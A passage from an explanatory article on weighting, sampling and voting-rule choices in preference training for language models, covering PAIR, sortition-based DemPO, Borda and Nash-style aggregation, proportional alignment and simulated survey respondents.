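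Weighting can matter even when it doesn't change which response has more support. In the earlier example, it reduced support for response A from 60% to 53.75%. A preference model that fits those shares exactly scores A 0.41 points higher than B without weights and 0.15 points higher with them. Under the tuning objective described earlier, the best possible tuned model multiplies the original odds of producing A instead of B by e^(score difference / β). If β is 0.1, a common value, the odds rise about 58-fold without weights and 4.5-fold with them.

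### Weighting the loss or changing the sample

Replication, resampling and loss weighting are all meant to minimize the same average loss, but they can behave differently during training. Developers usually adjust a model after each small random batch of data, a method called stochastic gradient descent. With loss weighting, a rare group seldom appears in a batch but has a large effect when it does.

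An, Ying and Zhu (2020) illustrate the problem in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, using a model with one adjustable number. One group makes up 60% of the population but 10% of the data, so its weight is 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step based on that group moves the number by 0.5 × 6 = 3 times its distance from the group's best value, leaving it twice as far away on the other side. With resampling, the group appears in 60% of steps, and each step covers half the distance. In their simulation, the weighted version ended at the worse of two solutions, while the resampled version stayed near the better one.

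Most rater weights are much milder. If comparisons from both groups affect the model about equally strongly, the average squared size of a training step grows by a factor of

sum of (population share² / pool share) = 0.35² / 0.60 + 0.65² / 0.40 = 1.26

compared with resampling. In An and colleagues' example the factor is 3.8. The 1.26 is also 1,000 divided by 793, the effective sample size calculated earlier, so the unequal weights that make a survey estimate less precise also make training less steady. Resampling fixes only the unsteadiness. Showing the model the same person's choices again doesn't add any information about what other people prefer.

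Research on language models has found similar results. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained translation models on tens of millions of sentence pairs for languages such as French and Czech, but only 600,000 for Romanian. The models learned Romanian faster when it was sampled more often than when its loss was given more weight, but strong oversampling led to overfitting. Given enough training, the two methods reached the same loss on held-out data. Li, Xu and colleagues recommend oversampling heavily at first and then returning to the natural proportions. Few rater pools are that unbalanced, so either method should work for moderate weights, and resampling is safer for large ones.

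### PAIR's test of replication

Replication needs no change to the training software. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a version called Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR). It calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them by a constant, K, and rounds the results:

number of appearances = round(K × weight)

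In the experiment, type A raters made up two thirds of the pool and type B raters one third, but each type made up half the population. The weights were therefore 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B. Setting K to 4/3 turns these into 1 and 2, so every type B label appears twice.

Real weights rarely convert so easily to small whole numbers. Rounding 0.583 and 1.625 directly gives one and two appearances, so graduates would make up 43% of the data instead of 35%. Multiplying the weights by K = 12/7 before rounding gives one and three appearances and a graduate share of 33%. An exact match would take 14 and 39 appearances, and training on that many copies would be wasteful.

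Eckman and colleagues simulated raters using 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment on screen layout. For each tweet, they took 12 real labels and calculated p, the share that were "offensive". A simulated type A rater labelled the tweet offensive with probability p − β, and a type B rater with probability p + β, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The value of β, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, sets how far each type differs from the average.

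| Simulated pool | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed, with fewer labels | 6 | 3 |
| Skewed, with the full number of labels | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, was trained five times on each dataset. Calibration was measured as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and p. Training on the skewed pools produced worse calibration, and this gap widened as β grew. The adjusted pool did about as well as the representative one.

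F1, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases with false alarms, barely differed between the pools, which makes sense because it depends only on the yes-or-no labels. Suppose 70% of the population would call a tweet offensive and β is 0.2. In the two skewed pools, the figure would be about 63% and 60%. A model trained on either pool would underestimate the share by 7 to 10 points but still give the right label. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss this error, which could matter a great deal in preference training because the tuned model responds to the size of the score difference.

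PAIR did not improve the results for hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the labels. For middle values of β, the representative pool was worse calibrated than the other three. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of their simulation. The choice of benchmark probably also contributed. If none of the 12 original raters called a tweet hateful and β is 0.2, type A raters never call it hateful and type B raters do so 20% of the time. The representative pool averages 10%, but the benchmark is still the original 0%. The skewed pools average 7% and 5%, so they look better calibrated only because they contain fewer type B raters.

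Restricting the test to tweets on which the original raters were closely divided avoids this problem. On these tweets, PAIR improved calibration for offensive language, and the results for hate speech were also more promising.

This is good evidence that replication can correct a known imbalance, but the simulation made the task easy. Only the rater's type made the two groups differ, and the weights used exactly that type. Eckman and colleagues also created only one simulated dataset for each setting. PAIR tests yes-or-no classification with at least nine labels per item, whereas a preference model often must learn from pairs that only one person judged.

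### Choosing a training panel by lottery

Sana and colleagues tested weights on real preference data in February 2026. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), is based on the lottery used to select many citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy question. Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, then choose from the volunteers to form a panel that meets quotas, such as 19 to 21 women among 40 members.

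Many panels can satisfy the same quotas. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXIMIN, an algorithm that calculates the probabilities for a lottery among these panels. It makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. One assembly had 35 places and 312 volunteers, so an equal lottery without quotas would have given everyone an 11.2% chance. LEXIMIN gave every volunteer at least a 6.7% chance, while an older method gave at least one person no more than 0.32%.

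These chances are closely related to survey weights. Suppose LEXIMIN chooses a panel of 100 from the earlier pool, with a quota of 35 graduates. Each graduate has a 35/600, or 5.8%, chance of selection, and each non-graduate has a 65/400, or 16.3%, chance. These are the post-stratification weights divided by 10. With several overlapping quotas, the two methods can give different results.

DemPO uses the lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" is a single panel drawn from it, and the developer trains only on that panel's comparisons. The "soft panel" keeps everybody and uses each person's chance of selection, π_i, as their weight. If L_i is rater i's average penalty and k is the size of the panel, then

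hard-panel loss = (1 / k) × sum of L_i over the panel's members

average hard-panel loss over the whole lottery = (1 / k) × sum of (π_i × L_i) over all raters

The second line follows because rater i is on the panel with probability π_i. It equals the soft-panel loss because the π_i sum to k.

Sana and colleagues applied both methods to PRISM. They set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, allowing each group's share to differ from its target by up to a tenth of that target. The largest panel that met these quotas had 145 people. They then used DPO to train the 1-, 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight language model. Every model received 3,538 updates, so those trained on smaller datasets saw each comparison more often.

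| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 |
| PRISM's representative American subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 |

The test used 75 rules for chatbots that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the rule. For the largest Llama model, the soft panel beat the full pool 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%), and the hard panel beat it 61.8% of the time (60.2% to 63.4%). At all three sizes, the hard panel came first, followed by the American subset, the soft panel, the full pool and the untrained original.

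### How far the DemPO results support representative training

The panel matched American demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members belonged to PRISM's American study group. Another 27 were in the British group, and the rest were elsewhere. A married Christian graduate in London could therefore stand in for one in Ohio. This substitution assumes that people with the same seven characteristics have similar preferences wherever they live, which is doubtful for political and social questions. Sana and colleagues describe including people from outside the American group as a practical compromise, because restricting the pool to Americans would have left fewer people to fill the quotas.

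The 2-point advantage of soft weighting is small enough for other explanations to matter. The full-pool version didn't divide by N_i, so it differed from the soft panel in two ways, either of which could have caused the improvement. GPT-5.2 also chose the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time. If the soft-panel model wrote slightly longer answers, that tendency could explain part of its lead. No one checked whether the American public would prefer its answers.

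The hard panel's advantage is much larger, but it comes from a single panel. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the test results, without drawing new panels or retraining. The intervals therefore show that this model did better on these questions, but not how another panel from the same lottery would have performed. The later conference version, retitled *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, also describes a single sampled panel.

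Two panels that meet the same quotas can differ in many other ways. De Azevedo and Gölz (*Maximally Random Sortition*, 2026) point out that LEXIMIN's lottery usually includes only a few of the possible panels, and that very different lotteries can give everybody the same chance of selection. When they removed one category of quotas, such as age, LEXIMIN-type lotteries often had no chance of meeting some of the removed quotas. They propose choosing at random among all the panels that meet the quotas. This would avoid limiting the draw to a handful of panels, though the result would still depend on the luck of a single draw.

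### Why the hard panel beat the soft weights

One loss produced a much better model even though the two are equal on average, because that equality holds for a given model, and training on different panels produces different models. For example, if a panel of one is drawn by lottery from two people who disagree about a pair of answers, soft weighting trains the model to predict an evenly divided public. Hard selection trains it to favour one answer strongly, depending on who is drawn. The two losses are identical when averaged over the lottery, but neither of the possible hard-panel models resembles the soft one.

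A lucky draw could explain the result, but so could repetition. Training went through the hard panel's comparisons about 20 times and the full pool's only twice. The American subset, which involved no lottery and was repeated about 12 times, also beat the soft panel. Both small datasets therefore beat both large ones, as one would expect if repeated training on less data helped the models on this test, whoever the raters were.

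Sana and colleagues partly addressed this by training the two small-data models for fewer steps, until their parameters had changed about as much as the other models' had. The order stayed the same. However, the models still saw the hard panel's comparisons about 12 times and the American subset's about 7 times, so repetition remains a plausible explanation. A better test would be to train a model on comparisons from 145 randomly chosen raters for the same number of passes. If it did as well as the hard panel's model, matching the population would not be the reason for the panel's success.

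They suggest that the hard panel beat the American subset because LEXIMIN protects rare groups and treats similar people equally. This can't explain why the hard panel also beat the soft panel, whose weights come from the same lottery.

They might have weakened the soft weights slightly by dividing each batch's weighted penalties by the batch's total weight. If a batch contained only one comparison, its weight would cancel out completely. Their figures imply about 32 comparisons per update, so the weakening should have been small unless the software did the division within smaller groups.

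### When weights stop working

Weights may also lose their effect on a neural network as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, giving one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the networks early in training, but after many passes through the data, networks trained with very different weights gave similar answers.

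Weights can lose most of their effect during training because a large network can eventually fit every example. Suppose one person judged each pair of chatbot answers. The preference model can keep raising the score of each chosen answer until it is, say, 7 points ahead, where the penalty is only about 0.001. Multiplying that penalty by a weight of 0.583 or 1.625 makes little difference. Weights matter most when the model cannot fit every judgment. If 100 people judged the same pair and 60 chose A, the weights still determine the best score difference however long training lasts.

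Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the finding mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) showed that, for a broad family of weighting methods, large models end up close to the result of ordinary unweighted training. Regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values, doesn't prevent this if it is too weak to stop the model from fitting the training data. Byrd and Lipton found that stronger regularisation preserved some of the weights' effect, but their influence then depended on a setting unrelated to the population.

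Stopping training early can preserve the benefit of weighting. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network to recognise four handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and only 10 of each of the others. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two rare digits apart last, after about 183 steps, whereas with weights it was improving evenly on all four digits by step 70. In the simplified model they used to explain this, weights change how soon the network learns each distinction but not the solution it eventually reaches.

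Removing data from the larger group has a more lasting effect. In a test on photos of celebrities, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that a large model trained this way had an error rate of 15.1% on the group it served worst, compared with 25.6% for a smaller model trained with weights. For small models that can't fit all the training data, *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) favours weighting because it uses all the data. Large models can also be trained on all the data: *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) describes earlier work that overcame the problem by changing the form of the loss function instead of just multiplying it by weights.

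These studies mostly weighted different kinds of images or text, whereas rater weights apply to different people, who may disagree about the same text. The danger is probably greatest for datasets like PRISM, where few pairs have more than one judge. Replicating comparisons wouldn't help there, because the model can fit three copies as easily as one. In datasets with many judgements of the same pair, such as part of Community Alignment, the model can't fit every conflicting judgement, so the weights can affect what it learns.

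The fading effect of weights probably doesn't explain DemPO's modest result for the soft panel, because that model trained for only two passes through the data. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment with BERT, which developers usually train for three or four passes, the effects of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Larger models may fit their data faster, but two passes is still early in training.

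### What to check, and in what order

The cheapest checks come first, since they can show that weighted training isn't worth attempting.

1. Find pairs that many raters judged, and calculate the results with and without weights. If they barely differ, weighting is unlikely to change the model much.
2. Add up each group's share of the total weight in the final training data, after dividing by N_i, rounding any copies and removing unusable comparisons. Calculate the effective sample size from the number of raters, not the number of comparisons.
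3. Train a baseline that divides by N_i but doesn't use population weights. Train the weighted model on the same comparisons for the same number of updates, and repeat both with several random starting points.
4. Save both models at regular intervals and test their calibration on weighted judgements from raters whose data played no part in training. If the models' predictions become more alike as training continues, stop earlier or collect more judgements of the same pairs.
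5. If loss weighting makes training unsteady, try resampling with the same weights.
6. Before training on a selected panel, draw several panels and an equal number of random groups of the same size. Train on each for the same number of passes, and prefer the panels only if they do better by more than the panels differ among themselves.

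## Combining the answers when groups disagree

Even when a rater pool matches the population exactly, it can be unclear what a preference model should learn from it. Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and both groups understand the question the same way. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If raters compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks the answers by their total share of wins.

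| Answer | Representative pool (60/40) | Skewed pool (70/30) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 |
| B | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 |
| C | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 |

B wins in the representative pool, although most people prefer A to B, while A wins in the skewed pool. A developer who noticed the skew and weighted the raters back to 60/40 would therefore turn a model that favours the majority's choice into one that favours B. The developer may want this, since B is everybody's first or second choice and 40% of people rank A last. Whether the correction helps depends on how the answers should be combined, so the developer has to choose the pool's composition and the combination rule jointly.

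The fitted scores also get the comparison between A and B wrong. In the representative pool, B scores about 0.31 points higher than A, so the model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. No three scores can reproduce all three pairwise results, so the formula matches only each answer's total number of wins.

### Preference training as a Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by their wins against all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference training follows this rule when the data contain what they call hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed.

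A survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives a short proof. Training reaches its best fit when, for every response y,

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all candidate responses z = y's actual average win rate

The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the same equation in 1929 in a paper on tournament results.

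The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can score each response independently. A real model uses the same parameters to score every response, which can cause stranger failures. For example, the survey describes a theorem showing that a simple linear preference model can score response A below response B even when every rater prefers A.

The result also depends on which responses the raters see. If someone adds a paraphrase of C to the 70/30 example, B gains another unanimous win and overtakes A by 2.3 to 2.1, though nobody's opinion has changed. Language models often produce several versions of one answer, so this could easily happen. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) tests for the same weakness in 1,519 questions from Pew surveys. It estimates how much each political group liked each option, then varies how often the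 options would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, and the top option changed for 136. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others, but someone has to decide how similar responses must be before their weight is reduced.

Raters can exploit the rule too. If the 60% in the first example pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win with 1.2.

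### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate a more serious problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers the benefit by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should mention them. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving them out, so the preference model learns to give higher scores to answers that omit them.

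If the grants were worth only 1 point to the poorer students, the average effect would be −0.6 points, but people would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always use such comparisons to rank options correctly by average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

Shirali and colleagues make a good case that a single model should aim for average benefit. They show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of different people's scores gives a ranking that doesn't change with arbitrary details of how those scores are expressed. Equal weights are the natural choice unless there is a reason to count some people more.

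To estimate the average, a developer needs to know something about who made each comparison. Knowing only that two comparisons came from the same person allows a partial correction to DPO. A full correction is possible if people are grouped into types with similar preferences and one person of each type judges every pair. If d is the difference between two responses' scores for one type, the odds that this type chooses the first response are e^d. The odds that all types choose the first response, rather than all choosing the second, are the product of these odds, which is e raised to the sum of the differences. The developer can therefore estimate the average from the pairs on which all types agree.

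Unfortunately, this method can use only the pairs on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any training penalty of this kind that is consistent, meaning it reliably finds the right model given enough data, must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. With ten types, each independently as likely to prefer one answer as the other, only about 0.2% of pairs would be unanimous. Consistency therefore conflicts with sample efficiency, which means not wasting data.

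In a test with three artificial types who preferred different text lengths, the method raised DPO's agreement with the true average from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers redrew each pair's judgements until all three types agreed, which would be unaffordable with human raters. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a preference model for each type, averaging the models' scores, and using the averages to relabel the data.

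### One model for everyone

A single model for all groups is often the only realistic choice, because it may be unclear what kind of person is asking. The Borda count suits a single model better than its critics sometimes imply, because it favours answers that most people can accept and doesn't require information about who the raters were.

The same tendency can produce bland results. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average benefit, but although nobody strongly prefers medium, the Borda count picks it.

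A developer who prefers majority rule can change the training. Many teams already do so, perhaps unintentionally, when they replace several raters' judgements of a pair with the majority verdict. The model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win (the Copeland rule), so A wins in the 60/40 example. *Differential Voting* (2026) designs training penalties to match particular voting rules. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that ordinary training follows the majority when only one rater judges each pair. But the majority on each pair is then just that rater, who may disagree with most of the public.

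Nash learning from human feedback is another form of majority rule. It looks for a model whose answers no other model could beat more than half the time. In the example, that model always gives A. If a majority preferred A to B, another preferred B to C, and a third preferred C to A, it would give each of the three answers some of the time. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, in the worst case the method loses about as little average benefit as any method can with anonymous comparisons.

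Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) proved in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* that when the penalty for departing from the original model is small, Nash learning can make an answer less likely after a rater moves it up their ranking. DPO never does this, but under DPO, adding a rater who puts an answer first can make that answer less likely. DPO's results also depend on the original model. In the example, DPO with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of B over A by about 21, so A would remain more likely than B if the original model produced A 30 times as often as B.

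### Predicting how opinion divides

A preference model can also predict the split in opinion that a poll would report, instead of giving each response one score. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) do this in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* with a small set of preference models that have different weights. In the example, two models reproduce every share exactly. One ranks the answers A, B, C and has a weight of 60%, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 40%.

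Their method needs no information about the raters, and the set can be small. In tests, it predicted the shares better than the best possible single ranking. That is a weak baseline, because a single ranking has to predict 0% or 100% for every pair. A Bradley–Terry model would be a fairer comparison, because it can predict shares in between, such as 60%.

The component models may not correspond to real groups. Suppose half the population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but then B has half the first choices and A has none. A developer can't distinguish these two populations using pairwise shares alone. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives a similar example with six chatbots.

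Another approach is to give each reply a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They tested their models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. An ordinary preference model trained on both kinds of choice scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Another model learned a range for each reply, and the replies were compared by the bottom of their ranges. This reduced the figure to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The result is good evidence that the spread of scores contains useful information, although the conflict was between two sets of instructions and not between groups of people.

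*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that raters' disagreements often form separate clusters, which a single average and spread would hide. Comparisons alone also cannot determine the average and spread, because different values can fit the same comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this problem by adding rough labels of each response's quality.

The best argument for predicting how opinion is divided is that it keeps information the developer may need later. The developer can show users several answers, write one that acknowledges the disagreement, or apply a voting rule and explain why. But the developer still has to choose among these options. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few researchers have gone on to train a language model to match a population's opinions.

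### Models for particular groups

A model can predict a population's overall split correctly and still be wrong about every group in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the correct overall share, 50%.

Training a separate model for each group avoids this and makes the most sense when people can choose their model. It would also solve the Pell Grant problem, since low-income students' preferences would no longer compete with everyone else's.

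Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested group-specific training with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated replies to prompts about gender. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. These scores don't show which model in each pair is better, because the groups disagreed about which replies were emotionally aware and a single scale can't be neutral between them.

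Members of the same group also often disagreed about toxicity. Agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A model of "conservative preferences" would therefore misrepresent many conservatives, much as a national model misrepresents many citizens. Small groups may also provide too little data to train a model.

The same study found that training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. That supports preserving disagreement within a group, but the full dataset also had about three times as many ratings, which may explain part of the gain.

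Some researchers would go further and model each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes learning individual preference models and letting a jury of them decide. Individual models need a lot of data about each person, and a chatbot tailored to one person could reinforce whatever that person already believes.

### Population-proportional alignment

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; International Conference on Learning Representations 2026) proposes giving each answer a probability that reflects how many people rank it first, and sets out four requirements, or axioms.

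| Axiom | Requirement | Borda count | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Moving an answer up people's rankings never makes it less likely | Yes | No |
| Pareto efficiency | If everyone prefers one answer to another, the model favours it | Yes | Yes |
| Population-proportional alignment | An answer's probability is at least some fraction, α, of the share of people who rank it first | No | No |
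| Population-bounded manipulability | By lying, a group can't raise its favourite's probability above a limit set by the group's size | No | No |

The difficulty is that pairwise comparisons don't reveal first choices. They do set an upper limit, because everyone who ranks A first also prefers it to each alternative. The share who rank A first can't exceed A's lowest share in any pair. The algorithm finds this limit, u, for each answer and divides by the total:

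probability of an answer = u for that answer / sum of u over all answers

In the 60/40 example, the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 1, so the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. In the 70/30 pool, it gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. A skewed sample still causes an error, but the error is in proportion to the skew instead of changing the winner.

The match isn't always exact. In the two populations where every pair is tied, all three limits are 0.5 and each answer gets a third, even though one of them is nobody's first choice. The data can't distinguish these populations, so no algorithm can do better in both. The protection against lying is also partial. The paper guarantees only that a group with 40% of the population can't push its favourite above 70%.

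Making recommendations proportional can make them less popular overall. Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred its recommendations to a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard preference training. But standard training gave some people's favourite films no chance of being recommended, whereas the new method gave every film at least about 49% of its proportional share. A setting in the algorithm gradually shifts its recommendations towards the majority's choice. However, no rule can guarantee proportionality and also always choose an answer that beats every other.

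The evidence from language models is weaker. In a test with simulated preferences among ten colours, the method beat the original model 62% of the time, while DPO beat it 86% of the time. The method raised the worst-served group's fraction from 0% to 9%. On a larger set of prompts, it raised that fraction from 38% to 50% for differences in style, but only from 13% to 14% for differences in expertise. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the answers in this second test, so neither test shows how human raters would respond.

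The method is most attractive for creative requests, where variety is welcome and people can ask again. It is harder to defend when someone needs one piece of advice. A person who strongly prefers A would get B 40% of the time, and correct proportions across all users would be little comfort to them. The method also ignores second choices, so B would not be chosen more often for being acceptable to everyone.

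### Questions that preferences should not settle

All these methods assume that the answer should depend on what people want, but for many questions it shouldn't. If a tenth of the population believed that antibiotics cure flu, a proportional model could tell one user in ten that they do. If most people believed it, a majority-rule model could tell every user. The objection also applies to rights. A majority might enjoy replies that mock a religious minority, and a more representative sample would measure that preference more accurately without making the replies acceptable.

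One reply is to divide the task as Coyne suggests, so that the public chooses only among answers that experts have found accurate. In *Beyond the Binary* (2024), Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues asked three annotators to sort 150 examples from preference datasets. The annotators judged that 106 of the prompts had several correct answers and 44 had only one. An existing preference model's scores correlated with estimates of public preference at 0.80 for the prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for the others. These figures are rough, because the estimates were the annotators' guesses about how ten people would choose, but they suggest that the rule for combining answers matters most when a prompt has several correct answers.

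Rights need different treatment because they are meant to hold even when they are unpopular. Before raters see any replies, a developer can exclude those that reveal someone's home address or encourage violence against a group. Halpern and colleagues' 2025 paper offers a way to remove preference models that disagree unusually often with the population. This is no substitute for excluding such replies, because it would remove some extreme views but could also remove an unpopular defence of a minority.

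Someone has to decide what counts as a fact or a right, so a democrat could object that these limits only move the problem. A company that makes those decisions in private has a great deal of power, which is a reason to make the rules openly, with public debate and legal oversight, and not to infer them from clicks. A rater choosing between two replies may not have thought about the people a reply could harm, and may never have heard their side. Shirali and colleagues similarly regard trained models in general as tools for making decisions, not as a true representation of what people collectively want.

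Public opinion is still worth measuring on questions it shouldn't decide. A developer who knows that most people wrongly expect antibiotics to cure flu can train a chatbot to explain why the drugs don't work, instead of just contradicting the user.

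## Filling gaps with simulated respondents

Weighting can't supply the views of people missing from a pool, such as residents of India in PRISM, and multilevel regression with post-stratification could only extrapolate from people elsewhere. Some researchers now use language models to fill such gaps. One approach has a model answer in place of people who weren't reached. The other has a model turn real people's answers to an ordinary survey into comparisons between chatbot replies.

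To simulate respondents, a researcher first collects a set of profiles, preferably from a census or a survey, so that the mix of people matches the population. The researcher then puts one profile into a prompt (a 47-year-old woman in a small Polish town, say), adds a question with its answer options, and asks the model to answer as that person. The researcher repeats this for every profile and adds up the answers as a pollster would. To simulate a rater, the researcher asks which of two replies the person would prefer. Asking a model for its own opinion, with no profile, tests the model itself.

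### Turning survey answers into comparisons

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which holds answers from 156,658 people in nationally representative samples from 92 countries, and builds its dataset in four steps.

1. They sorted the survey into 59 groups of related questions and kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions such as whether elections are fair.
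2. They drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, in proportion to the population's mix of sex, age and education.
3. For each respondent and question group, they gave a language model the person's demographic details, the questions and the person's answers. The model wrote five requests for advice, each with a reply that the person should prefer and one that the person should not.
4. A second prompt expanded the short replies into the kind that a chatbot would give.

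If a respondent said that children should learn obedience, the model might write a request from a parent whose teenager ignores a curfew, with one reply recommending firm rules and another recommending more freedom. The paper reports about 500,000 comparisons in total, although 2,000 people with five requests for each of 41 question groups would make 410,000.

The values in this dataset come from 2,000 real people, but none of them saw the replies, and a model predicted which ones they would prefer. The prompt also told the model to take sides in both replies, so the comparisons can't show whether people want a balanced reply. This matters because CoVal's participants wanted to hear both sides on a universal basic income. With 100 people per country, the margin of error is about ±10 points on an evenly divided question, and generating more comparisons per person doesn't reduce it.

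Most of the validation was automatic. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the original survey answers and 78% of the time using the comparisons, against 20% by chance. Agarwal and colleagues then trained a Llama model for each country. Training narrowed the gap between the models' advice and national scores from GLOBE, an older study of more than 17,300 middle managers, by 16% to 28%. In a separate test for India with equal amounts of data, PLURAL reduced the gap by 18.1%, while comparisons written from invented personas reduced it by 7.0%. This is the best evidence that the survey answers contribute something a model would not supply on its own. But the trained models kept only about 18% of the variation between countries.

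The 176 evaluators, recruited through Prolific, judged the trained models' replies, not the comparisons. They said which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. The table shows how often they chose the PLURAL-trained model's reply.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| A model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

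Neither result for Brazil was statistically significant, nor was the overall 57%. The researchers also chose the 36 prompts on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the advantage on everyday requests is probably smaller. A more direct test would be to show people replies written from their own survey answers and record which ones they choose.

### Weighting simulated people to match a survey

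In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2026) create a varied set of simulated respondents, which they call agents, and weight them so that their combined answers match a real survey's results. The agents don't have to copy real people one by one, and the method needs no demographic records.

In the first stage, a language model writes profiles from attributes such as political ideology or a cognitive bias. The system measures how much the answers to each question vary and writes more profiles of the kinds that produce variation. In the second stage, a regression discards most of the agents and weights the rest.

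Suppose two agents remain. The first has an 80% chance of saying yes to question 1 and a 30% chance of saying yes to question 2. For the second, the chances are 40% and 60%. In the real survey, 50% said yes to question 1 and 52.5% to question 2. Weights of 25% on the first agent and 75% on the second reproduce both results. If the agents' chances of saying yes to a new question are 90% and 20%, the predicted share of the population saying yes is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 20 = 37.5%. But if only 30% of the public had said yes to question 1, no weights could have matched that result, because both agents say yes more often.

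Across 14 surveys from Pew's American Trends Panel, the mean squared error on questions held back from the fitting was 0.014, at a cost of about $0.80 per survey. For answer shares, the typical error is about 12 percentage points (√0.014 ≈ 0.118), which is far too large to show which of two replies people prefer when the split is close. The weights also don't describe subgroups, since an agent with a weight of 25% need not resemble any actual quarter of the population.

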